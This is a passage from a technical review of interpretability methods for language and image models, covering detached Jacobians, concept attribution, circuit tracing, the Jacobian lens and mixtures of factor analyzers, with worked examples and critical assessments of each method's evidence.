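| Derivative times input, 0.928·x | 0.928 | 1.020 |

The held-constant map and the first-order Taylor approximation are both exact at x = 1. One step away, the held-constant map misses more than a fifth of the change, while the Taylor approximation is off by about 0.001. The ordinary Jacobian fails Golden's reconstruction test because it has the right slope but lacks the offset, as the last row shows.

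The held-constant map can get the direction of change wrong. At x = −2, σ(x) is 0.119, so the map predicts that the output rises with x, but the true slope is −0.091. Moving x from −2 to −1.9 lowers the output from −0.238 to −0.247, whereas the map predicts a rise to −0.226.

A linear map that holds a normalisation layer's divisor constant is exact for the original input but can be wrong for others. Suppose a layer divides each vector by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). With the divisor held at 5, doubling the input to (6, 8) doubles the output, but the real layer returns (0.6, 0.8) again. Holding attention constant has a similar effect. If a token takes 90% of its information from one word and 10% from another, the map describes what the token copies from each word, but not what would happen if a change in the prompt reversed the two percentages.

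Golden acknowledges all of this, calls the models "pointwise" linear and expects the detached Jacobian to change drastically a short distance from the input. He argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing in between. The inputs are discrete, but people usually want an explanation to predict what a change would do, and replacing one word with another is a much larger step than 0.1.

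A second problem arises even at the single point where the map is exact. A gated activation is a product, like the score h₁·h₂ in the opening section. At (2, 1) the score is 2. Holding h₁ constant gives the weights (0, 2), which attribute the whole score to h₂, while holding h₂ constant gives (1, 0), which attributes it all to h₁. Both sets of weights reproduce the score exactly. The gradient, (1, 2), shows that both entries matter, but multiplying it by the input gives 4 instead of 2. The explanation can therefore depend on what the researcher holds constant, and we can't use the reconstruction error to judge which choice is better.

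### What the singular vectors decode to

Golden interprets a matrix of 9.4 million entries by using the singular value decomposition to split it into the channels described in the previous section. Golden then translates each channel's output direction into words with the model's final layer, and decodes its input direction by finding the tokens with the most similar input vectors.

For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions decode to words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some tokens with no clear relation to the prompt. The same analysis works on each layer's output. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only", early layers give unintelligible tokens. From about layer 25, the decoded tokens include "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and near the final layer some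 are "coast", "beach" and "route", or places such as Edmonton and Memphis.

The matrices are close to having a single channel. Golden measures this by the *stable rank*, the sum of the squared gains divided by the largest squared gain. For the first token of 100 short phrases, the stable rank averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. In Llama, the other channels together therefore had about 6% of the strongest channel's squared gain.

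A matrix that contains no information about the model's workings would share several of these properties. For a prompt with one token, take

M = y*·x*ᵀ / ‖x*‖²

M can be built from the input and output alone. It reproduces y* exactly, because x*ᵀx* equals ‖x*‖². It has one channel, so its stable rank is 1. Its output direction is that of y*, which decodes to the predicted word, and its input direction is that of x*, which decodes to the word in the prompt. Golden's matrices, by contrast, are built from the model's real weights. But M would also have exact reconstruction, a low rank and singular vectors that decode to "most" and "bridge", so these properties are little evidence of how the model got from input to output.

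The weaker channels are more informative, because M has no weaker channels. Golden categorized some of their contents for the 100 phrases. For 38 phrases, Qwen's weaker channels contained related words in other languages, mostly Chinese. For example, "The broken" produced the Chinese words for "vase" and "window". For 33 phrases, they contained fragments of words. Golden says the foreign words appear in nearly every example, which doesn't match the count of 38 out of 100.

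A channel's contribution for a given prompt depends on both its gain and the input's component along its input direction. A channel with a gain of 10 contributes only 0.1 if that component is 0.01, while a channel with a gain of 1 and a component of 1 contributes 1. A low stable rank therefore isn't enough to conclude that a few channels suffice to compute the output.

As a causal test, Golden took the detached Jacobian of an intermediate layer for the prompt "The Golden Gate", applied it to other prompts, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Golden presents three examples, one per model, as pilot results. If one channel dominates the matrix, its output points along nearly the same line whatever the prompt, so the intervention may amount to adding a fixed "bridge" vector. Comparing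 the intervention with adding such a vector would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes anything.

### Concepts that add up to the output

The channels of a matrix need not match human concepts. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) address this by designing image classifiers whose exact linear map runs through a dictionary of concepts.

Their networks use B-cos layers, in which each unit computes

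(ŵ·x)·|cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the unit's weight vector scaled to length one, and cos(ŵ, x) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. With B = 2 and ŵ = (1, 0), the input (5, 0) points the same way as the weights and gives 5. The input (3, 4) has the same length but gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, so training pushes the weights to look like the patterns the unit detects. With the cosine held constant, the unit is linear, with weights (0.6, 0) for the second input. The layers have no biases, so a stack of them is again an exact matrix product.

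Into an already trained B-cos network, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder, also without biases. At each image position, it replaces the activation with a weighted sum of at most 32 directions from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. These directions are the concepts, and the remaining layers receive only the weighted sum. The score of class c is then exactly

score of c = Σ_k contribution of concept k to c

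where each contribution is the concept's strength at each position, multiplied by its input-dependent weight and added up over all positions. In one photograph, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" score. A similar sum traces each concept's strength back to individual pixels.

The explanation is exact for the network with the autoencoder inserted, which differs from the original network. Inserting the autoencoder reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%.

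Other sets of contributions can also add up exactly to the output. The output of the B-cos unit above doubles when its input doubles, and for any such function the gradient times the input equals the output. At (3, 4) the gradient is (0.984, −0.288), and 0.984 × 3 − 0.288 × 4 is 1.8. The second entry contributes −1.15 under the gradient but nothing under the held-constant weights. Raising that entry from 4 to 4.1 lowers the output from 1.80 to 1.77, so the held-constant weights miss a real effect here. It is good for an explanation's contributions to add up to the output, but they can still be wrong.

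A deletion test is more informative. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts one at a time, starting with those that contributed most, and tracked the class score and the network's accuracy. Both fell faster with this ordering than with orderings based on gradients or on Sobol indices, a measure that uses random perturbations. They plot the curves without giving a summary number. In one early block, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse, because a small set of concepts contributes to every decision. Ordering by contribution still did best when they left that set in place.

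This shows that the contributions rank concepts well. It doesn't test their sizes, because removing a concept changes the activations in later layers, which changes the weights of all the other concepts. One could test the sizes by deleting a single concept and comparing the drop in the score with the contribution FaCT assigned to it.

The other two evaluations concern whether people can make sense of the concepts. The C²-score measures how consistently a concept picks out similar things in different photographs. It uses a separate image network, DINOv2, to describe the pixels that activate the concept, computes how similar these descriptions are across pairs of photographs, and subtracts the similarity for a concept with random pixels. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of a B-cos network.

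Volunteers in a 38-person study also found the concepts much easier to interpret than the channels. Showing which pixels activated a concept raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on a five-point scale. However, the plotted comparison includes only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the pixel maps. Some of those scores will have been low by chance, so a second group of raters would probably have scored the same concepts higher even without the maps.

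### Replacing part of a language model for one prompt

Anthropic's interpretability team took a different approach in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), building an interpretable stand-in for the model and leaving the original unchanged. The team mainly studied an 18-layer language model. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention step and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The team trained a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a dictionary of features, but it predicts the MLPs' outputs instead of reconstructing an activation.

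They then build a *local replacement model* for a particular prompt. According to *Paper of the Day*, a set of notes on the work, this model fixes the attention patterns and the divisors of the normalisation layers at their values for that prompt, which makes all interactions between features linear. Golden also holds these two terms constant, along with a third, which the transcoder replaces here. If one feature is active with a strength of 2 and the frozen path from it to a later feature has a weight of 0.3, it contributes exactly 0.6 to the later feature's input. Drawing all the important contributions gives an *attribution graph*, which leads from the words of the prompt through the features to the predicted token.

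According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the work, even the largest transcoder led to the same most probable token as the original model on only 50% of prompts. The local replacement model still matches the original's output on the prompt it was built for, because it adds back the transcoder's error at each layer and token. These corrections appear in the graph as uninterpreted error terms. Because agreement on the output is again guaranteed, a better indication of quality is how much of the output flows through features rather than error terms.

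Freezing attention leaves another gap. The graph shows what the model copied from an earlier word, but not which features made the model attend to that word.

Since the stand-in may work differently from the original model, *Circuit Tracing* also includes causal tests on the original. These tests suppress or strengthen a feature and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Unlike the match on the output, they can fail, so they provide the real evidence for a graph. But they also move the model away from the point where the researchers froze it, so a failed prediction could mean that the graph is wrong or that the change was too large for a linear map to be accurate.

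### How far local linearity extends

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, April 2026) provides some evidence on how large a step is too large. It uses ordinary Jacobians, with nothing held constant, for one layer at a time. Each Jacobian describes how the last token's activation after a layer responds to small changes in its activation before that layer. If a layer were perfectly linear, its Jacobian would be the same for every prompt.

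The paper computed 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B and compared them in pairs, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and includes only each matrix's strongest channels. For unrelated prompts, the score was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, it varied less across layers and was about 0.5 in the middle ones. The paper reports consistent results for other models.

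The score has a blind spot, though. Its formula is

‖(U_W·Σ_W)ᵀ·(U_X·Σ_X)‖_* / (‖Σ_W‖·‖Σ_X‖)

where U_W and U_X contain the output directions of the two matrices, Σ_W and Σ_X their gains, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. The input directions don't appear. Suppose that one Jacobian responds only to changes along the first axis, another only to changes along the second, and both send the result in the same output direction. Their score is a perfect 1, yet no change along either axis affects both outputs. A score of 0.8 therefore means that a layer writes to similar directions whatever the prompt. It leaves open whether the layer responds to the same changes in its input, which is what a linear explanation of a concept would need.

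Skifstad and colleagues also examined the linearisation error itself. If A is the Jacobian of a layer φ at a reference activation z, the error after a step δ is

r(δ) = φ(z + δ) − φ(z) − A·δ

For a smooth layer, the error of a linear approximation is at most (L/2)·‖δ‖², where δ is the change in the layer's input and L measures how strongly the layer curves. In one study, researchers estimated L for each layer from the largest error observed, then used it to bound how far activations could drift from a reference path over the whole model. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual drift stayed below this limit at every layer. The test is not very demanding, because L came from the worst case in runs of the same kind and an upper limit can hold even when the errors are large.

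The drift is expressed as a fraction of the activation's typical size, which can make a linear approximation look better than it is. A transformer layer adds an update to its input and passes on the sum. Suppose the activation has length 100, the layer adds an update of length 5, and the linear approximation gets that update wrong by 2. The error is about 2% of the activation but 40% of the update.

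Skifstad's group used one fixed set of Jacobians to plan changes to the activations at every layer. These changes cut the share of Gemma-2-2B's outputs that were toxic from 4.16% to 0.18%, which is indirect evidence that the approximation is good enough for some purposes.

Errors in single layers can also compound over a whole model, so a layer-by-layer similarity of 0.5 to 0.8 is compatible with the shallow slopes that Hernandez and colleagues had to correct in GPT-J. It is also compatible with Golden's expectation that the whole model's matrix changes drastically over a short distance, although he doesn't measure how fast it changes. Measuring r(δ) for the whole model, with steps as long as the distance between two real prompts, would show how far from its input a local explanation holds.

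## Averaging local derivatives into one map: the Jacobian lens

An LRE averages the Jacobians of eight subjects and covers one relation, which a researcher must choose in advance. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages Jacobians over ordinary text instead. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Each derivative is local to one prompt, but their average is a global linear map, with one matrix per layer that applies to every input. The concept labels come from the model's vocabulary, so researchers don't need to supply them.

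### From a thousand prompts to one matrix

Let h_{ℓ,t} be the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and let h_{final,t′} be the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the word after token t′. A small change to h_{ℓ,t} can affect the final activation at the same token and, through attention, at every later one. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 text passages of 128 tokens each, and compute the Jacobian of h_{final,t′} with respect to h_{ℓ,t} for each token t and each t′ from t onward.
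2. Average all these matrices:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

3. Multiply a new activation h from layer ℓ by J_ℓ.
4. Decode the result with the model's own last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The lens outputs a ranking of the whole vocabulary. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", applying the lens to the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

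Each row of W_U·J_ℓ is the J-lens vector of one token. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the activation, just as in a linear probe. The lens therefore amounts to tens of thousands of global probes, obtained without training. A concept whose word spans several tokens has no vector of its own, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black".

Two older lenses decode activations in a similar way. The logit lens applies W_U directly to the intermediate activation, as if J_ℓ were the identity matrix. The tuned lens uses a linear map with an offset at each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction.

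The J-lens formula averages over the later tokens t′, but the paper's pseudocode sums over them, and *REVEAL* (2026) describes the official code as doing the same. This makes no difference if all prompts have the same length and every pair of tokens counts equally, because the sum is then a fixed multiple of the average and the normalisation removes the constant factor.

Unlike an LRE, the lens has no offset. An offset alone can do much of the predicting. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee's team found that the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity and that its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its offset, which is the same for every input. The J-lens can't succeed that way, but its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Either these layers don't yet contain anything the model could put into words, or an average derivative doesn't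 approximate the model well across so many layers.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

To test whether the model uses "spider" to get to "8", Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant". Let v_s and v_a be the J-lens vectors of the two words. The method finds the numbers c_s and c_a that bring c_s·v_s + c_a·v_a as close as possible to the activation h, and then exchanges them:

h_new = h + (c_a − c_s)·v_s + (c_s − c_a)·v_a

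If c_s is 5 and c_a is 1, this subtracts four units of "spider" and adds four of "ant". Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. After the swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered "6".

They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that fits the replacement became the most probable in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

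This is stronger evidence than the editing test for LREs, where the edit used derivatives of the same output that the test measured. Here, the vector for "ant" comes from derivatives of the model's tendency to output "ant", but the test measures whether the model outputs "6".

The "spider" vector might still contain a bit of "8", so swapping it could change the answer directly. In that case, swapping the intermediates should work at the same depth as swapping the answers. Gurnee's team found that the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the animal.

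To test whether one vector can serve many different computations, the team replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in the model's activations on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. They did the same with months, animals and number words. The correct answer for the new word ranked first in 76 of 192 trials across 16 types of prompt, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the activation contained little of the original word's vector before the swap.

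The lens can also surface a concept that the model isn't using for the task. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Replacing the "Spanish" vector with the "French" one changed the author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages. Something other than the "Spanish" vector must therefore keep the text in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-lens vectors as the contents of a "global workspace", a shared store that many parts of the model can read from and write to, alongside a larger amount of more specialised processing.

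### Comparison with probes and other lenses

The researchers also built an ordinary probe for each intermediate concept, such as China, by averaging the activations over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average over all the intermediates. They then split this difference of means into its best approximation by a positive sum of 25 J-lens vectors and the remainder. The table shows how often a swap along each direction produced the new answer on 90 prompts.

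| Direction of the swap | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The part of the probe made of J-lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens strengths held at their original values | 6% |

The part made of J-lens vectors accounts for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but it produces most of the probe's effect on the answer. A difference of means includes everything that tends to accompany the concept, and much of that apparently has little influence.

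The last row is harder to interpret. The strengths held constant are those of the concept's name and the 25 tokens in its approximation. For China, these tokens could easily include "Chinese" or "Beijing". If the question is about the language or the capital, holding their strengths constant blocks the answer itself, so the drop to 6% may not mean that the effect passed through the concept "China".

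A better competitor for the J-lens is the paper's own *template lens*, a global probe fitted to data. For each of about 12,700 words, Gurnee's team had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, and averaged the model's activations at the point just before it. With μ_w as this average, μ as the average over other words and Σ as the covariance of the activations, the word's vector is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

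where λ is a small ridge penalty and I is the identity matrix. For single-token words, the two lenses did about equally well. On one set of questions, the template lens was slightly worse at surfacing the intermediate concept and somewhat better at swaps, and on another set the order was reversed. The J-lens got much worse for words of several tokens, while the template lens didn't.

Averaged derivatives don't clearly beat a good global probe for words chosen in advance. Their advantage is that one set of backward passes gives the J-lens a vector for every token, whereas the template lens takes a few hundred runs of the model per word. The template lens also tends to show the final answer in early layers, skipping the intermediate steps.

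The tuned lens also tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. In a prompt whose answer is the colour of Mars, it gave "red" from the point where the J-lens readouts began to make sense, while the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediates, the J-lens recovered them better than the logit and tuned lenses did, though it was only slightly ahead of the logit lens on two sets. On multi-step questions, removing an intermediate's J-lens vector changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. Ten prompts were enough to build a J-lens that outperformed the other two.

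The recovery score gives the J-lens an advantage because it counts an intermediate as recovered if it appears at any layer. A lens whose readout keeps changing has more chances to be right than one whose readout settles on the answer early. Counting how often unrelated words of the same kind appear, such as other planets, would show how large this advantage is. The advantage can't explain the results of the removals and swaps.

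### An average derivative as a least-squares fit

Why should an average of derivatives be a good readout at all? Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, argue that it approximates the best linear fit from an activation to the model's later outputs. Let y = f(h) be the average of the present and future final activations. The slope of the ordinary least-squares fit is

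W* = cov(y, h) · cov(h)⁻¹

Stein's lemma, applied earlier to noise around one input, also applies to the model's activations if they follow a Gaussian distribution. The average Jacobian of f then equals the slope matrix from a global linear regression.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include a correction term for this, but nothing guarantees that the term is small. If the activations were split evenly between the two saturated points on the tanh(2s) curve from the discussion of LREs, the average derivative would be 0.14, but the least-squares slope would be 0.96. The lens's normalisation would remove this error if it were uniform across directions, but if only some directions are saturated, the lens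 will underrate them.

The argument has a second gap, because the model's output depends on more than one activation. Gurnee's group mention this when they use the same lemma to motivate the template lens. Suppose a name occurs early in a prompt and a later activation also contains it, but the model copies the name to the output directly from the early token. A regression gives the later activation a large weight because it predicts the output perfectly, but its Jacobian is zero because changing it doesn't affect the output. The regression and the Jacobian therefore differ even if every activation is Gaussian, and this difference is why one might prefer a derivative to a regression.

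Yan's group offers measurements on the open model Qwen3-8B as support for the least-squares account. The error from curvature and the error from non-Gaussian activations both shrink toward the last layers, as does the lens's total error. But every lens should improve closer to the output, so this trend doesn't favor the least-squares account over other explanations. Their formula for the total error also adds a squared error in the output to a squared error in the slope, which is only correct if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction.

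### A reproduction on an open model

The same work is more useful as an independent check of the method. Yan and colleagues fitted a J-lens to Qwen3-8B using 200 Wikipedia passages and tested it on Gurnee's six kinds of prompt. They counted the layer-token pairs where an intermediate concept was among the top ten words.

| Jacobians included in the average | Average count |
|---|---|
| All pairs of tokens | 18.7 |
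| The 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians | 22.1 |
| The 1% with the largest Jacobians | 16.5 |
| Only pairs with t′ = t | 17.1 |
| Only pairs with t′ later than t | 15.0 |

The intermediates show up in a much smaller model from another company. Using only the effect on the *present* token kept 91% of the count, so the effects on future tokens add less than the definition of the lens might suggest. Keeping the largest fifth of the Jacobians raised the average count by 18% but slightly reduced it for multi-step questions, the kind that Gurnee's main swap test used.

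The experiment includes no other lens and no swaps, so it supports the finding that the J-lens reveals intermediate concepts, but not the findings that it does so better than the alternatives or that the model uses the vectors. Other groups have begun to use the lens. *U-Space* (2026) uses it to study uncertainty in language models, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses it to study signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

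### Large, steady and consistent effects

Ostrow and colleagues start with the averaging, which can produce a Jacobian unlike any of those averaged. Suppose that one context multiplies the first entry of an activation by 1 and the second by 0.1, and another context does the reverse. Each context has one strong channel and one weak one, but their average multiplies both entries by 0.55, so its two channels are equally strong.

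To find out what survives, they follow a small step along a direction v. Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one later token, G_c the average of K over the later tokens in context c, and J the average of G_c over all contexts. They define three quantities:

a(v) = average length of K·v

ρ_τ(v) = average length of G_c·v / average length of K·v

ρ_c(v) = length of J·v / average length of G_c·v

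The magnitude a is how large the effect of the step typically is. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the share of it that remains after averaging over later tokens, and the context coherence ρ_c is the share of the rest that remains after averaging over contexts. Both shares lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the three cancels the intermediate terms:

length of J·v = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The table works this out for an effect on a single output, with two contexts and two later tokens in each.

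| Effects in context A | Effects in context B | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4, −2 | 4, −2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 2 | −4, −2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The effects are equally large in all three rows, but the lens registers them fully in the first, weakly in the second and not at all in the third. It therefore responds most strongly to directions whose effects are large and consistent across tokens and contexts. The topic of a document probably has effects like this, unlike the grammatical role of the next word.

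The equation is an identity that holds for any collection of matrices. It explains what the lens selects, but one has to measure whether a given concept in a language model has large, steady and consistent effects. Ostrow's definition also starts with the next token, whereas Gurnee's includes the current token, which contributed a good deal in Qwen3-8B.

None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues show with a two-dimensional example that a direction selected by the lens can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the activations' variance. In the example, a step along the first axis has the same effect everywhere, while a step along the second has an effect of the same size whose sign alternates between tokens and is random between contexts. The average Jacobian therefore keeps only the first axis. If the activations have 100 times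 as much variance along the second axis, the selected direction explains 1% of the total. If the two variances are swapped, it explains 99%, although the Jacobians are the same.

This is compatible with a surprising result from Gurnee's group, who found that sparse sums of J-lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. It means that the low figure is no reason to think the J-lens vectors are unimportant, though it doesn't predict the figure, since 90% would have been just as compatible.

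### Three hidden dials and four language models

To test the theory on trained networks, Ostrow's team needed concepts whose coherence they could set. They generated sequences from three hidden dials, each with two or eight positions. One token in five reveals the positions of all three dials, and the others reveal nothing, so a network has to keep track of the positions to predict the next token. The team could derive the best possible predictor for this task and calculate its three factors exactly. They then trained small two-layer transformers, eight per experiment, and checked whether the lens's strongest directions corresponded to the dials in the predicted order.

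Some dials were more likely than others to jump to a random position. A reading of a stable dial stays useful for longer, so it has a larger total effect. The lens ranked the dials from most to least stable in every network.

One dial stood still apart from random movements, one advanced a quarter turn per step, and one advanced a half turn per step. Their predicted lag coherences were 1, 0.35 and 0.24, respectively. The lens ranked the dials in this order in every network at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

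In the context coherence test, a key in the preceding token determined whether a dial's position appeared correctly or reversed. The lens again recovered the predicted order, but with more noise.

The team also predicted how stable a motionless dial must be to outrank a turning one. In 220 further transformers, the actual crossing points were within about 0.07 of the prediction, on a stability scale from 0 to 1. This is a good result, since the team derived the formula from an ideal predictor rather than from the networks themselves. However, three independent dials are much simpler than the concepts in a language model, where thousands of features overlap.

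The evidence from real language models so far concerns only the claim that an average Jacobian can be unlike the individual Jacobians. The team computed 768 Jacobians in each of four models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B), from the middle layer to the last layer, one token ahead. The texts included Swahili encyclopedia articles, recipes and computer code. The team then compared the 100 largest gains of each Jacobian with those of the average. In a two-dimensional plot of these spectra, the average lies away from the individual Jacobians in all four models.

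The plot shows that a difference exists but not how much it matters for decoding. An average can be useful even if it matches no single case, as average household size is for planning a city, and Gurnee's group average in order to remove what is specific to one prompt. But the result rules out reading the lens as a description of what the model does with an activation in any particular prompt. Nobody has yet measured the two coherences for named concepts, such as "spider", in a large model.

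### Effects that cancel

A concept can matter in every prompt and still be missing from the lens, because its effects can cancel when they are averaged. Suppose a direction in a language model means "give the opposite answer". It turns "yes" into "no" in half of the prompts and "no" into "yes" in the other half. Its average effect on each word is zero, although it changes the answer in every prompt. The average gradient of h₁·h₂ in the opening section was zero for the same reason.

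However, effects cancel separately for each output. If the same direction always makes the model a little more likely to output "opposite", that effect remains after averaging, and the word can appear in the readout. A concept vanishes only if all its effects average out. The lens is better suited to concepts whose names the model tends to output than to ones that only modify how it processes other concepts. A word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

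In trained networks, local effects may cancel less than the algebra allows. In the experiment with keys, one dial appeared reversed exactly half of the time, so its context coherence should have been zero, but it was much higher in the transformers. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to handle such dependence on context through directions whose own effects stay the same. If large language models do this too, complete cancellation could be rare, but the only evidence for this comes from the dials.

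Ostrow's team recover effects that alternate between tokens by multiplying each Jacobian by a weight that oscillates with the distance between the two tokens before averaging. With weights of +1 and −1, the effects 4 and −2 in the table above average to 3 instead of 1. Changing the speed of the oscillation revealed the dials that turned at the matching speed. No single set of weights works across prompts for effects that reverse between contexts. Recovering those effects would require grouping the contexts in which they agree and averaging within each group, which produces a separate map for each group instead of a single global one.

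## Regions of activation space with their own directions

Activations from similar contexts tend to lie close together, so one way to group them is to divide activation space into regions and describe each separately. This gives several directions in total, but far fewer than one per input. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) do this for language models in *From Directions to Regions*, using a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from 1996. MFA needs no labelled examples, unlike concept activation regions. It also groups the activations themselves, whereas Mikriukov's team grouped vectors already fitted to single images.

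### A centre and a few directions

An MFA describes an activation x in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k·z + ε

Here μ_k is the region's centre, the columns of W_k are its directions, z holds the distance moved along each direction, and ε is noise. The model assumes that z follows a standard Gaussian distribution and that the noise is independent in each entry, with variances Ψ that all regions share. The activations in region k then have the covariance

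C_k = W_k·W_kᵀ + Ψ

so each region is a cloud stretched along its own directions. The probability that x belongs to region k follows from Bayes' theorem:

r_k(x) = π_k·N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j·N(x; μ_j, C_j)

where N is the Gaussian density and π_k is the share of activations in region k. Within a region, the best estimate of z is

ẑ = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹·W_kᵀΨ⁻¹·(x − μ_k)

In this example, two regions of a plane are equally common, and the noise in each entry has a variance of 1. Region 1 has its centre at (0, 0) and the direction (2, 0), so its variance is 5 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Region 2 has its centre at (5, 0) and the direction (0, 2), so its variance is 1 along the first axis and 5 along the second. The point (3, 0) is closer to the centre of region 2, but it has a 75% probability of belonging to region 1. This is because it is 1.3 standard deviations from the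 centre of region 1, along that region's long axis, and 2 from the centre of region 2, along its short axis.

The same offset can mean different things in the two regions. The points (0, 2) and (5, 2) both lie two units above their centres. In region 2 this gives ẑ = 2·2/(1 + 4) = 0.8, a movement along the region's direction. In region 1 it gives ẑ = 0, and the model treats the whole offset as noise. The first principal component of the pooled data is the first axis, mostly because the centres lie apart along it. This global direction helps to tell the regions apart but misses the variation along region 2's own direction.

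An MFA with several directions per region determines only the subspace they span. Rotating the columns of W_k within that subspace leaves C_k unchanged, so every rotation fits the data equally well. A single column is therefore not a concept vector in the sense of the earlier sections, although it may happen to line up with a concept.

### From film genres to the word "National"

Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. They trained each of the twelve MFAs on 100 million activations. Training started from ordinary clusters, then adjusted the centres, directions and noise together to maximize the probability of the observed activations.

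Some regions cover a broad theme. In one such region in Llama, moving an activation toward the centre made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more probable. Moving it along one of the region's directions favoured "fantasy" and "RPG", while moving it along another favoured "detective" and "espionage". Other regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National", where one direction favoured "League" and "Hockey" and another favoured "Committee" and "Congress".

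The main unsupervised alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which builds every activation from a single global dictionary. On 50 activations per method, the group measured the share of each decomposition that made sense in context, weighting the parts by length. The share was 96% for the MFA and 29% for SAEs, but the two figures rest on different criteria. An SAE feature counted if its published description fitted the context, while an offset within a region counted if annotators saw a concept that the activation shared with its nearest neighbours but not with distant points. An MFA decomposition also has only two parts, so a long, interpretable centre is enough for a high score.

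### Swapping a continent

A causal test gives a better comparison. In the MIB benchmark, each method must isolate the part of an activation that carries one variable, such as the continent of a city. Replacing that part with its counterpart from another input should change the model's answer as predicted. A second task, MCQA, concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

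Shafran and colleagues trained new, much smaller MFAs on the benchmark's training inputs, with 25 or 50 regions for the facts about places and 100 or 250 for MCQA. A supervised mask then selected the useful centres and directions, as it does for SAEs in the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Masked entries" is desiderata-based masking, a supervised method that learns which entries of the activation to swap. "Trained subspace" is distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns a global subspace from the outcomes of swaps.

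| Model | Variable | Principal components | SAE | MFA | Masked entries | Trained subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
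| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

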